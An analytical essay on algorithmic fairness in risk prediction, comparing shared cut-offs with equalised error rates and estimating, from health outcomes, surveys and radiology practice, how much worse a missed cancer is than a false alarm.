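The second group has twice as many wrongful flags among fewer healthy people, so its wrongful-flag rate is more than twice as high. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that, in general, two groups with different base rates can have equal missed-case rates and equal precision only if their wrongful-flag rates differ.

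*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) holds the error rates equal instead. If a test misses 20% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, half of its flags are right in a group with a base rate of 20%, and about 63% are right in a group with a base rate of 30%. A doctor would have to interpret the same positive result differently depending on the patient's group.

A cost ratio fixes the cut-off, though, and a shared cut-off does not guarantee equal precision. We can see how the same cut-off affects error rates by treating the earlier population of 1,000 as group A and adding a group B with twice the base rate. The risks are calibrated in both groups.

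| Risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 300 |
| 5% | 300 | 260 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 60% | 100 | 240 |
| Positive cases | 100 | 200 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the cut-off is about 9%, so the clinic flags everyone in the bottom two bands of the table. It misses a larger share of cases in group A (20%) than in group B (8%), but wrongly flags a larger share of healthy people in B (32%) than in A (13%).

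The clinic could equalise the missed-case rates at 8% by also flagging 240 of the 300 people in group A whose risk is 5%. At a ratio of 10, finding 12 more cases would prevent 120 units of harm, but the 228 extra wrongful flags would add 228 units. The clinic could instead equalise the rates at 20% by sending home 120 of the people in group B whose risk is 20%. Missing 24 more cases would add 240 units of harm, while avoiding 96 wrongful flags would prevent only 96 units. Either way, total harm goes up, and all of the extra harm falls on the group whose cut-off moved.

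*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that this pattern is common. Any shared cut-off that flags some people but not others gives the group with the higher base rate a lower missed-case rate and a higher wrongful-flag rate, provided that scores mean the same in both groups and the ratio of group B members to group A members never falls as the score rises. In the table, that ratio climbs from 0.6 to 2.4. Camp reports that other researchers have found such distributions in data on loans, police searches and law school admissions.

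Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps. With base rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B, either the missed-case rate in A is at least twice that in B, or the wrongful-flag rate in B is at least 1.125 times (0.9/0.8) that in A. The guarantee is weak for rare conditions. With base rates of 1% and 2%, a wrongful-flag rate just 1% higher in relative terms would satisfy it. For a screening programme, the theorem therefore predicts the direction of the gaps much better than their size.

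*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) defines a "total unfairness budget", the amount of inequality a designer has to distribute. The budget is the mean squared error of the predictions multiplied by a measure of how much the mix of groups differs between people with the condition and people without it. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, the budget equals a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in calibration and in errors. In the first table, if the groups are the same size, the gap in wrongful-flag rates accounts for about 64% of the budget. The rest arises because, among people the classifier clears, 2.5% have the condition in one group and 6.7% in the other.

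Unless a designer makes the predictions more accurate, they can only move inequality from one part of this sum to another. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on data from COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. As they increased the penalty for unequal scores among people who did reoffend, that gap shrank, but calibration within groups got worse and the total grew because accuracy fell. The weights in the sum depend on how many people are affected and how far the groups overlap, not on harm, so a designer cannot use the sum to decide which gap to prefer. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out, so the total can be small even when two gaps are large.

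Two other papers extend the impossibility results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because the model could pass every test on the list and fail another. This standard is very demanding, since the failed test may compare something that nobody has a moral reason to care about. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows that with finite data, no learning procedure can always avoid unequal performance across groups, even if a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists.

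### Screening for diabetes at different cut-offs

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) illustrate the conflict with diabetes screening. They used a national health survey of 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. With that cut-off, a clinic would screen 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. It would miss 1.7% of the White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do.

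Equal missed-case rates require a lower cut-off for White patients and a higher one for Asian patients. The last two columns of this table come from the formula for the implied ratio, (1 − t) / t.

| Policy | Cut-off, White | Cut-off, Asian | Missed, White | Missed, Asian | Implied ratio, White | Implied ratio, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | under 0.1% | 66 | 66 |
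| Equal missed-case rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 110 | 39 |

Under the second policy, the clinic acts as if missing diabetes in a White patient were as bad as 110 unneeded screenings, and missing it in an Asian patient only as bad as 39. These numbers differ only because the policy is meant to make the two rates match; nobody has proposed that diabetes is nearly three times as harmful to White people.

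This leaves patients in both groups worse off. If the true ratio is about 66, screening 100 White patients with a 1% risk finds one case, a benefit of about 66 units, but causes 99 units of harm from needless screening. Not screening 100 Asian patients with a 2% risk avoids 98 units of that harm but misses two cases, a loss of about 131 units. The net loss is about 33 units in each group.

The example counts against requiring exactly equal error rates, but it doesn't refute Wu, Blume and Yeung's 2025 proposal as written. They suggest a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and the gap here is less than 2, so they would allow the shared cut-off. In the invented population the gap is 12 points, so they would have to move the cut-offs.

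Under Camp's conditions, the higher-risk group starts with fewer missed cases and more wrongful flags. Equalising either error rate requires raising that group's cut-off relative to the other group's. This makes it easier for the group to borrow in lending, where a flag means refusal, but in screening, where a flag leads to care, it takes care away from the group with more disease. The two halves of the 2025 proposal therefore have opposite effects on the groups most at risk, although Wu, Blume and Yeung present them as applications of one principle.

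### The case for a single cut-off

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal wrongful-flag rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Any decision based on a prediction risks a mistake. On Long's view, a procedure is fair if it gives each person's interests their proper weight given that risk, and it does this through its choice of cut-off. A lower cut-off for one group would treat some people differently from others who are equally likely to have the condition.

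Long's example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude anyone with a long stride, and a given stride predicts height equally well for men and women. Among people short enough to go, they might wrongly exclude 20% of the women (20 of 100) and 50% of the men (40 of 80). The gap arises because more men are tall. To close it, the organisers would have to admit some men while excluding women who were no more likely to be too tall.

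Long then supposes that officials used COMPAS to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in the data have a higher rearrest rate, so equal wrongful-flag rates would still require a higher cut-off for them, and some would lose the money. Equalising missed cases instead would also raise their cut-off, as it does for Asian patients in the diabetes example. A supporter of the 2025 proposal could therefore not avoid this result by answering that wrongful flags are the wrong error to equalise when a flag is a benefit.

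Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to error rates because they depend on people whose cases are nowhere near the cut-off. In the COMPAS data, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested had been labelled high risk (44.9%), against 349 of 1,488 White defendants (23.5%). Suppose the police had also arrested about 1,640 Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them scored as low risk and were not rearrested. The Black wrongful-flag rate would fall to 23.5%, even though the police had treated Black residents worse and the court had treated the original defendants no differently. A lender could close a gap in wrongful refusals in the same way, by advertising to very safe applicants from the group with the higher rate.

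Pfohl and colleagues recommend maximising net benefit within each group rather than comparing error rates. A shared cut-off does this if scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm in every group. They tested this on models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, which doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins. They defined the groups by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease.

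They trained some models in the ordinary way, either on everyone together or on each group separately, and others with penalties for gaps between groups or extra weight on whichever group the model served worst. Then they compared the net benefit to each group at the cut-offs in clinical guidelines. Ordinary training with a well-chosen cut-off typically gave every group at least as much net benefit as the fairness methods did, even where error rates differed. This result assumes that the records are equally accurate for every group and that clinics can treat everyone above the cut-off. The net benefit calculation also assumes that statins reduce risk by a constant proportion.

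Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* that ordinary net benefit is zero for every group if nobody is treated, even though a group with more disease is then worse off. They therefore add the share of the group that will stay healthy to the model's net benefit multiplied by the treatment's effectiveness. The result is scaled so that 10,000 would mean the disease placed no burden on the group. Using records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, they modelled referral, at a cut-off of 15%, to a prevention programme that cuts the risk of diabetes by 58%.

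| Group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

Nobody adjusted this model to equalise anything, yet the groups with the most diabetes gained the most from it, and the gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried referring a random 5% of people. This satisfies equalised odds, because in every group it misses 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without diabetes. It also narrowed the gap by 25, but only because it left both groups worse off than if nobody had been referred.

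### What a gap in error rates can reveal

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Hellman (2020) defends using error rates as evidence of unfairness. Hellman compares the ratio of the wrongful-flag rate to the missed-case rate in each group, starting from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed the maxim for White defendants but convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence would be discriminating. A large difference in the ratio between groups looks like the same kind of double standard.

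In Hellman's invented example of a medical test, about three-quarters of the people flagged are sick, among both Greens and Blues. The test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and misses 9% of sick Greens, so the ratio of its wrongful-flag rate to its miss rate is 6.5. It wrongly flags 8% of healthy Blues and misses 58% of sick Blues, a ratio of 0.14.

Hellman concedes that the appearance can mislead, because the maxim applies to people with the same amount of evidence against them, while a group's error rates cover everyone in it. For example, the ratio of wrongful-flag rate to missed-case rate is 0.67 in invented group A and 4 in invented group B, a sixfold difference, although the clinic used a cost ratio of 10 for both.

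Hellman therefore treats a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate. The records may be biased, as when arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If poor schools have left members of one group with less education, and a court treats little education as a sign of risk, the court uses past mistreatment to justify more of it, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. The argument also applies to credit, since a lender that relies on income or savings may penalise people for having faced discrimination at work.

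Camp doubts that error rates are useful even as a warning. Suppose a bank discriminates against Black applicants by lending only to those who are exceptionally safe. Its Black borrowers will repay more often than its White ones. A model tested on that bank's outcomes would wrongly predict default more often for White borrowers, and an auditor who relied on error rates would conclude that the bank was unfair to White people.

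Biased records are at least as serious a problem for the single cut-off, because it depends on accurate risk estimates. Paulus and Kent give the example of breast and thyroid cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in affluent communities partly because they look for them more often there. A model trained on diagnoses would direct screening towards those communities, screening would produce more diagnoses, and the new records would appear to confirm the model. The model would also appear well calibrated in an audit that used the same records. But equalising error rates would not help much. The records don't count an undiagnosed cancer as a missed case, so the recorded missed-case rate is too low in the communities with the least testing.

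A score can also be calibrated yet less informative about one group than another. Suppose group C has as many people at each true risk as group A, but the test cannot distinguish those at 5% from those at 20%. It gives all 400 a risk of 8.75%, their correct average. The scores are calibrated, but with the cut-off still at 9%, the clinic now flags only the 100 people at 60%. It misses 40% of the cases in group C and 20% in group A. At a ratio of 10, errors cost 440 units in C and 320 in A. The gap in missed-case rates reveals a real disadvantage for group C that neither calibration nor the shared cut-off shows.

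Moving the cut-off would not remove the disadvantage. If the clinic lowered group C's cut-off to flag the 400 people as well, it would miss only 5% of cases but make 405 wrongful flags, and the total cost would rise to 455. Group C needs a better test, which would be worth up to 120 units per 1,000 people. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a shared cut-off can be misleading when a model does not capture real differences in risk.

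Better information often means letting the model use group membership. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues removed race and ethnicity from their diabetes model, Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had a true risk of nearly 2%. At the 1.5% cut-off, the clinic would fail to screen almost 14% of Asian patients who stood to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients who did not. In the UK Biobank study, leaving out ethnicity cut the Asian group's gain from 55 to about 23. Hellman also thinks greater accuracy is the most promising route to fairness, and argues that American law allows more use of race inside an algorithm than designers tend to assume.

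### Costs that differ between groups

If the cost ratio differs between groups, the argument for a shared cut-off becomes an argument for different cut-offs. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) cites American recommendations on colorectal cancer screening, which imply a higher cut-off for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. A plausible reason is that older people have fewer years in which to benefit from early detection. Doctors can check that claim about harm against evidence, but no such claim supports the cut-offs of 0.9% and 2.5% for diabetes.

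Two groups can also have the same cost ratio even though errors do more harm in one of them. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment improves a sick person's quality of life by 60 points in one group and 45 in the other. Needless treatment lowers a healthy person's quality of life by 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second. The cost ratio is therefore 15 in both groups, which gives them the same cut-off of 6.25%. But a missed case does a third more harm in the first group, so equal missed-case rates would still leave its patients worse off.

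The difference can reverse whether a model looks better than treating everyone. Each group in the example has 100,000 people, half of them sick. The model misses 5,000 cases in the first group and 1,000 in the second, and wrongly flags 1,000 people in each. Net benefit over the whole population favours the model, at 0.4693 compared with 0.4667 for treating everyone. But the model's errors lose 352,000 points of quality of life, while treating everyone loses 350,000. Pooled net benefit gives a found case the same value in both groups, so it understates the harm in the group where the model performs worst. Wang and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit separately for each group and checking whether plausible differences in the stakes would change the conclusion.

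### Equalising a weighted sum of the errors

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a compromise that would keep scores calibrated while equalising one measure of error between groups. The designer can choose any weighted sum of the two error rates as that measure, including one that ignores one of the rates. A cost ratio could supply the weights.

Their error rates are averages of the scores, measured before anyone applies a cut-off. The generalised missed-case rate is the average chance of being healthy that the model assigns to people who have the condition. In the invented population it is 59% in group A and 52% in group B. The generalised wrongful-flag rate is the average risk assigned to people who don't have the condition. For calibrated scores, the base rate fixes the ratio of the missed-case rate to the wrongful-flag rate, at 9 to 1 in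 group A and 4 to 1 in group B. Within each group, a designer can therefore only lower both rates or raise both.

If the scores are already as good as possible, the designer can equalise the sum only by making the better-served group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues prove that the best method is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. To bring group B's generalised missed-case rate up to group A's, the clinic would discard the results of about 24% of group B and record their risk as 20%.

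Those people would all be above the 9% cut-off, so the clinic would flag them all. Group B's actual missed-case rate would fall from 8% to 6%, and its wrongful-flag rate would rise from 32% to 49%. The gap in missed cases between the groups would widen, even though their averages were equal.

The weights also determine which group counts as better served. If the designer counts a missed case as 10 times as harmful as a wrongful flag, the average harm per person is 0.65 units in group A and 1.15 in group B, where more people have the condition. To equalize the two, the clinic would now have to discard results from group A. But discarding all of them would raise the harm there only to 0.99, so this method can't make the groups equal.

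Pleiss and colleagues call their findings "unsettling". They expect most practitioners to object to withholding information at random, especially in health care and criminal justice. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a compromise between them.

### Does it matter whether everyone wants the same answer?

Paulus and Kent propose a way to tell when fairness between groups is at issue. They call a decision polar if everyone being assessed would prefer the same answer. A loan applicant, for example, wants a low estimate of default risk whether or not it is accurate, while the lender wants an accurate one. A decision is non-polar if the right answer depends on the person's own risk. A biopsy makes sense for a patient who probably has cancer but not for one who almost certainly doesn't, so patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate.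 They hold that fairness criteria apply to polar decisions, where people's claims compete. In non-polar decisions, they worry about biased data and models instead.

This distinction explains why equalising the rates looks so bad in the diabetes example. White patients with a 1% risk gain nothing from the lower cut-off, because screening does them more harm than good, and Asian patients with a 2% risk lose from the higher one, so no one is better off. In lending, a higher cut-off for one group benefits the applicants who get loans because of it, and the lender or other borrowers bear the cost. Wu, Blume and Yeung's rule is therefore least useful in cancer screening, their clearest case, at least when the clinic has room for everyone above the cut-off.

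When a hospital can scan only some of the people who would benefit, a non-polar decision becomes polar, because they all want to be scored as high risk. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this for lung cancer screening, where the best cut-off was 1.5% and their models flagged just under 5% of people. They then limited scans to 3% of the population and compared ways of dividing them between the most deprived fifth of people and everyone else. Among the efficient options, the choice of cut-offs changed the deprived group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and the whole population's by only 0.8. A lower cut-off for the deprived group therefore helped the people with the highest rate of lung cancer, with little loss to the population's overall score. Equalising missed-case rates would tend to raise the cut-off for this higher-risk group.

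Lending isn't purely polar either. A borrower who defaults may end up with debts and a damaged credit record, and would have been better off with a refusal. Even if every applicant wants the loan, Paulus and Kent's distinction shows only that applicants have competing claims, not that equal wrongful-refusal rates are the right way to settle them. Suppose a lender achieves equal rates by refusing people in one group at a 20% risk of default and people in the other at 30%. It then treats a default as 4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal in the first group and 2.3 times as bad in the second. If the cost ratio already included everything a refused applicant loses, the lender would need a further reason to count a refusal in the second group as worse. Hellman's compounding injustice could be such a reason, but it depends on the particular group's history, which the relative cost of the two errors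 doesn't capture.

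## How much worse is a missed cancer than a false alarm?

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* treats a missed cancer as far more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that a miss does great harm and a false alarm does little. Both assumptions need checking, because earlier detection would save the lives of only a minority of women with breast cancer, and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy and months of worry. Estimates of how many times worse a miss is range from about 10 to more than 4,000, depending on whether they are based on health outcomes, surveys or what doctors do.

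### What a missed cancer costs

The patient has cancer whether or not screening finds it, so a miss does harm only if the delay in diagnosis leads to harsher treatment or an earlier death. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies for the Canadian task force that issues screening guidelines. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), they estimate that an untreated breast cancer lowers a woman's quality of life by about 0.08, whether screening found it or it appeared after a normal mammogram.

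The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, took this approach when it modelled tests for bowel cancer. NICE assumed that a patient with a false negative result would still have symptoms and would get the right diagnosis a year later. The harm from the error came from the chance that the cancer would reach a worse stage during that year.

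In breast screening, most of what researchers know about misses comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015) reports that interval cancers make up 28 to 33% of the breast cancers in women who attend screening. When radiologists went back to the earlier mammograms, they could see signs of cancer in only about 35% of cases. A more cautious reading of the same images would not have found the other 65%.

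RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* notes that interval cancers have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The missed diagnosis explains only part of this, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between appointments. Løberg and colleagues report that women with interval cancers do no worse than women who decline screening. A woman whose cancer the clinic misses therefore seems to lose little beyond the benefit of screening.

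That benefit is large for a few women and small or absent for the rest. Keen and Keen (2009), in *What is the point*, combined American death rates with the results of screening trials and estimated that earlier detection saves the lives of fewer than 5% of women whose cancer a mammogram can detect. The epidemiologist Stephen Duffy objected, in Health Imaging's *Study questions efficacy of mammo screening*, that direct results might be more trustworthy than a model built from different sources.

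But Løberg and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. They estimate that inviting 1,000 women to screening every two years for 20 years from age 50 prevents 2 to 3 deaths from breast cancer. Their other figures imply about 48 cancers among those women, so screening prevents about one death for every 20 cancers.

### What a false alarm costs

Of 1,000 European women who attend for those 20 years, about 200 will have at least one false alarm and 30 will have a biopsy because of one. The risk of a false alarm is higher in the United States. Løberg and colleagues put it at 30% over ten years. *Preliminary Results of a New Auxiliary Mechatronic Near-Field Radar System*, which surveys the drawbacks of mammography, cites 61% for women screened every year and 42% for those screened every two years.

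Doctors can hardly keep the suspicion to themselves, as Wu, Blume and Yeung suggest, because a woman called back for more tests after a routine mammogram will probably guess why. Pillay and colleagues estimate that a positive screening result lowers quality of life by 0.07 until further tests settle the matter. By that estimate, a woman waiting to learn whether she has cancer is almost as badly off as one who has just learned that she does. Once tests have ruled out cancer, the estimated loss is 0.03 to 0.04, close to the smallest difference that matters to the Canadian public.

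Women can wait more than six months to learn that a result was a false alarm. In one study that Løberg and colleagues cite, doctors had declared only 64% of women with false alarms free of cancer after six months, and about 90% after a year. In another, 55% of women returned to the outpatient clinic in the year after a recall, some of them up to eight times. Some women also have unnecessary surgery. In British data, 2.3% of women with a false alarm had a lumpectomy, an operation to remove the suspicious tissue, or 76 operations for every 100,000 women screened in a single round.

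Studies differ on how long the distress lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues, 2019) describes two European studies that followed 671 women with false alarms and 1,363 similar women with normal results. The women with false alarms were still worse off psychologically three years later. An American study found only a rise in anxiety that was gone within a year.

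A false alarm does little harm before anyone contacts the patient, but much more once she gets a recall letter. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram, and they confer or ask a third if they disagree. If one radiologist flags a healthy woman but they decide not to recall her, she never finds out, and the mistake takes up only the radiologists' time.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

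Some cancers would never cause symptoms because they stop growing, they shrink, or the woman dies of something else first. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis. They can't tell which cancers are harmless, so they treat them all.

Overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm, is neither a missed case nor a false alarm. The woman has cancer, so her recall counts as a found case, but she has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and drugs, without benefit. She would have been better off if the clinic had missed the cancer, even though that would have raised its missed-case rate.

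This lowers the average value of a detection, and with it the cost ratio. Suppose a share q of the cancers found are harmless, missing a dangerous cancer does harm H, and treating a harmless one does harm D. The average cost of a miss is then

M = (1 − q) × H − q × D.

For example, if H is as bad as 100 false alarms and D is as bad as 50, the cost ratio is 100 when there is no overdiagnosis. It falls to 92.5 if 5% of the cancers found are harmless, to 53.5 if 31% are, and to 19 if 54% are.

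Published estimates of overdiagnosis range from none to 54%. Løberg and colleagues report that statistical models tend to give estimates below 5%, while observational studies give 22 to 54%. They think the models' estimates are too low because the models assume that cancers keep growing, which harmless ones don't. They use 31%, from an American study with more than 25 years of follow-up, which means 15 overdiagnosed women for every 1,000 invited over 20 years. They also suggest that needless treatment may kill some women, since radiotherapy raises the risk of death from heart disease. This could help explain why trials have not found that screening reduces deaths from all causes.

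### A rough ratio from health outcomes

These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio. Suppose finding a cancer at screening saves a life one time in 20, and each life saved means 20 more years in good health. An average detection is then worth one year of healthy life. The 1-in-20 figure includes overdiagnosed women among those who gain nothing, but it leaves out the harm that treatment does them. If a false alarm lowers quality of life by 0.035, the total harm depends on how long the effect lasts.

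| How long a false alarm affects a woman | Healthy years lost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.009 | 114 |
| 1 year | 0.035 | 29 |
| 3 years | 0.105 | 10 |

The ratio doubles if detection saves one life in 10, and halves if each death takes away 10 years of life instead of 20. The calculation also leaves out money, unnecessary operations, and the milder treatment that some women get because screening found their cancer early. Even so, how long distress lasts is disputed, and the ratio is far above 10 if it lasts for months but only about 10 if it lasts for years.

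### How many false alarms people say they would accept

Another approach is to ask people. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm in CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

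Participants chose repeatedly between two scans. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. The enhanced scan found 95% of cancers but, in most questions, wrongly flagged more healthy people. Among 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, the enhanced scan finds one more case. The most extra false alarms a participant would accept to find that case is their cost ratio.

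The median was 2,250, with patients and professionals weighted equally. It was 1,250 for professionals alone and 4,250, the largest number offered, for patients alone. A quarter of participants (27 patients and 3 professionals) chose the enhanced scan however many false alarms it caused.

A ratio of 2,250 puts the cut-off at 1/2,251, or about 0.04%. The average person in the scenario has a 0.2% risk of cancer, nearly five times as high, so a clinic without a scan would send everyone for colonoscopy. The standard scan would only just be worth having, because a normal result lowers the risk to about 0.03%, just below the cut-off.

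The patients' median gives a cut-off of 0.024%, so even people with a normal scan would be above it. The clinic could therefore skip the scan and perform 5,000 colonoscopies to find 10 cancers. The researchers had told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one person in 500. At that rate, the 5,000 colonoscopies would also cause about 10 perforations.

Some people may really want that, but the answers about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, suggest that participants may have reacted mainly to the percentages. For one extra polyp found, the median participant would accept only 6 extra false alarms. A lower number makes sense because a polyp is much less serious than a cancer, but most of the gap between 2,250 and 6 arises because polyps are 125 times as common as cancers in the scenario. In percentage points, participants accepted a rise in the wrongful-flag rate of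 45 points for cancer and 15 for polyps, only a threefold difference. People who reacted mainly to the percentages would have given much the same answers, although the questions also showed the numbers of people.

Some answers were also easy to change. Of the 47 participants who at first accepted any number of false alarms to find one more cancer, 16 set a limit after seeing slides that stressed the harms. The experiment is good evidence that people think a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, and that patients feel this more strongly than professionals, but it is weak evidence for any particular ratio in the thousands.

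Surveys about mammography have tested much lower ratios of false alarms to cancers found. Mathioudakis and colleagues describe an online choice experiment with 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false alarms per cancer found, but the most these women would accept could be far higher.

Pillay and colleagues conclude, with low certainty, that most women would accept at least a few hundred false alarms to prevent one death from breast cancer. None of the studies they reviewed looked for an upper limit. The ratio is much lower per cancer found than per death prevented. If screening saves one life for every 20 cancers it finds, 200 to 300 false alarms per death prevented is the same as 10 to 15 per cancer found. On Løberg and colleagues' figures, European screening causes 67 to 100 false alarms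 for each death it prevents, which is well within what these women would accept.

When studies described a fairly small net benefit from screening, most women in their forties may not have thought it worth the harms, but a large majority of women in their fifties still preferred to be screened. Pillay and colleagues have low certainty in both findings.

Preferences about overdiagnosis are harder to interpret because many women have never heard of it. In two British surveys included in Mathioudakis and colleagues' review, only 29% and 53% of participants knew the concept. In one of the studies, some women said they would accept overdiagnosis of the entire population, which suggests they misunderstood the question.

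### The ratios implied by medical practice

Doctors' cut-offs imply much lower ratios than the CT colonography experiment. Radiologists in many countries report breast images using the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS system. A finding with at most a 2% chance of cancer is "probably benign", or category 3. A table in the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results* recommends looking at these findings again in six months, and asking a specialist whether to biopsy anything above 2%. The 2% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest edition leaves the overall structure of the categories unchanged.

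The 49 to 1 ratio applies to the choice between a biopsy now and a follow-up in six months. If a woman in category 3 has cancer, the harm of missing it now is a six-month delay. If the alternative to biopsy were waiting until her next routine mammogram, a miss would do more harm and the right cut-off would be lower.

Few findings may be close to the biopsy threshold. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites large studies that found cancer in about 0.4% of category 3 cases after two years. At one hospital, 8.8% of findings in category 4A, the lowest category that leads to biopsy, were malignant. If every woman had the average risk for her category, any ratio between about 10 and 255 would justify the same decisions. The threshold isn't binding either, since the *BIRADS Atlas Preface* allows a biopsy of a category 3 finding if the doctor or the patient insists.

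England has a similar threshold for people who see their family doctor with symptoms. NICE bases its recommendations for urgent cancer referral, with some exceptions, on a 3% chance that the symptoms are due to cancer, which implies a ratio of about 32. Few recommendations in its previous guideline used a threshold below 5%, which implies a ratio of 19. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the choice of 3% as a pragmatic one that the committee reached by consensus. NICE lowered the threshold in *Suspected cancer* (2015) to improve diagnosis, after considering the financial cost and clinical downsides of referring more people. The ratio of 32 therefore reflects what the health service was willing to spend as well as how patients fare.

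No official risk threshold exists for recalling a woman after a mammogram, so researchers infer one from what radiologists do. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, used data from an American trial in which 0.59% of women had cancer. They started from a curve that plots the share of cancers a radiologist finds against the share of healthy women recalled. At the cut-off that minimises total cost, the slope of this curve equals the odds against cancer divided by the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The odds were about 168 to 1 and the slope was close to 1, which gives a ratio of about 162. Other assumptions gave ratios from 66 to 227.

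A ratio of 162 means recalling women whose risk is only 0.6%, about the average in the trial. However, the method assumes that radiologists already recall the right number of women. Some may recall more because they fear being sued, which would raise the implied ratio even if they considered a missed cancer no worse than their colleagues did.

Dutch radiologists recall far fewer women. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 of them to mark how suspicious each mammogram looked on a sliding scale during their normal work. The 40,829 scores show what would happen at other cut-offs. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of mammograms. Flagging another 0.5% would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, with about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Flagging 0.5% fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and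 avoid about 18 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. The current cut-off is therefore better than either alternative for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is between about 18 and 35 times as bad as a false alarm.

The Dutch programme as a whole has fewer than three false alarms per cancer found, but that average includes many obvious cancers.

Recall practice also varies within countries. Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers*, studied 5.1 million screening visits in the United Kingdom and found that clinics recalled between 1.6% and 8.4% of women. Every 80 to 84 additional recalls were associated with about one fewer interval cancer. This doesn't translate directly into a cost ratio, because some of those recalls would also find cancers that would not have been diagnosed before the next appointment, including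 harmless ones.

### For whom is the ratio far above 10?

| Decision | Cut-off | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a mammogram, Dutch radiologists | 2.8% to 5.4% | 18 to 35 |
| Urgent referral for symptoms, England | 3% | 32 |
| Biopsy instead of a six-month wait, BI-RADS | 2% | 49 |
| Recall after a mammogram, American radiologists | 0.6% | 162 |
| CT colonography experiment, professionals | 0.08% | 1,250 |
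| CT colonography experiment, patients | 0.02% | 4,250 |

Every ratio in the table is above 10, so Wu, Blume and Yeung are right about the direction and probably right about the rough size. They have less support for treating the ratio as obvious. American and Dutch radiologists look at the same kind of image, yet their implied ratios differ by a factor of at least four. A clinic that switched from one ratio to the other would recall many more or many fewer healthy women, and knowing only that the ratio is "far above 10" would not help it choose between them.

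The ratio is likely to be highest for a flag that only triggers a second reading, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. It is lower for a recall, especially for a woman who stays anxious for years or has little to gain from early detection. Women in their forties are less likely to have cancer, and that lower risk already counts against recalling them. Their low chance of benefit should also reduce the ratio only if finding a cancer does them less good.

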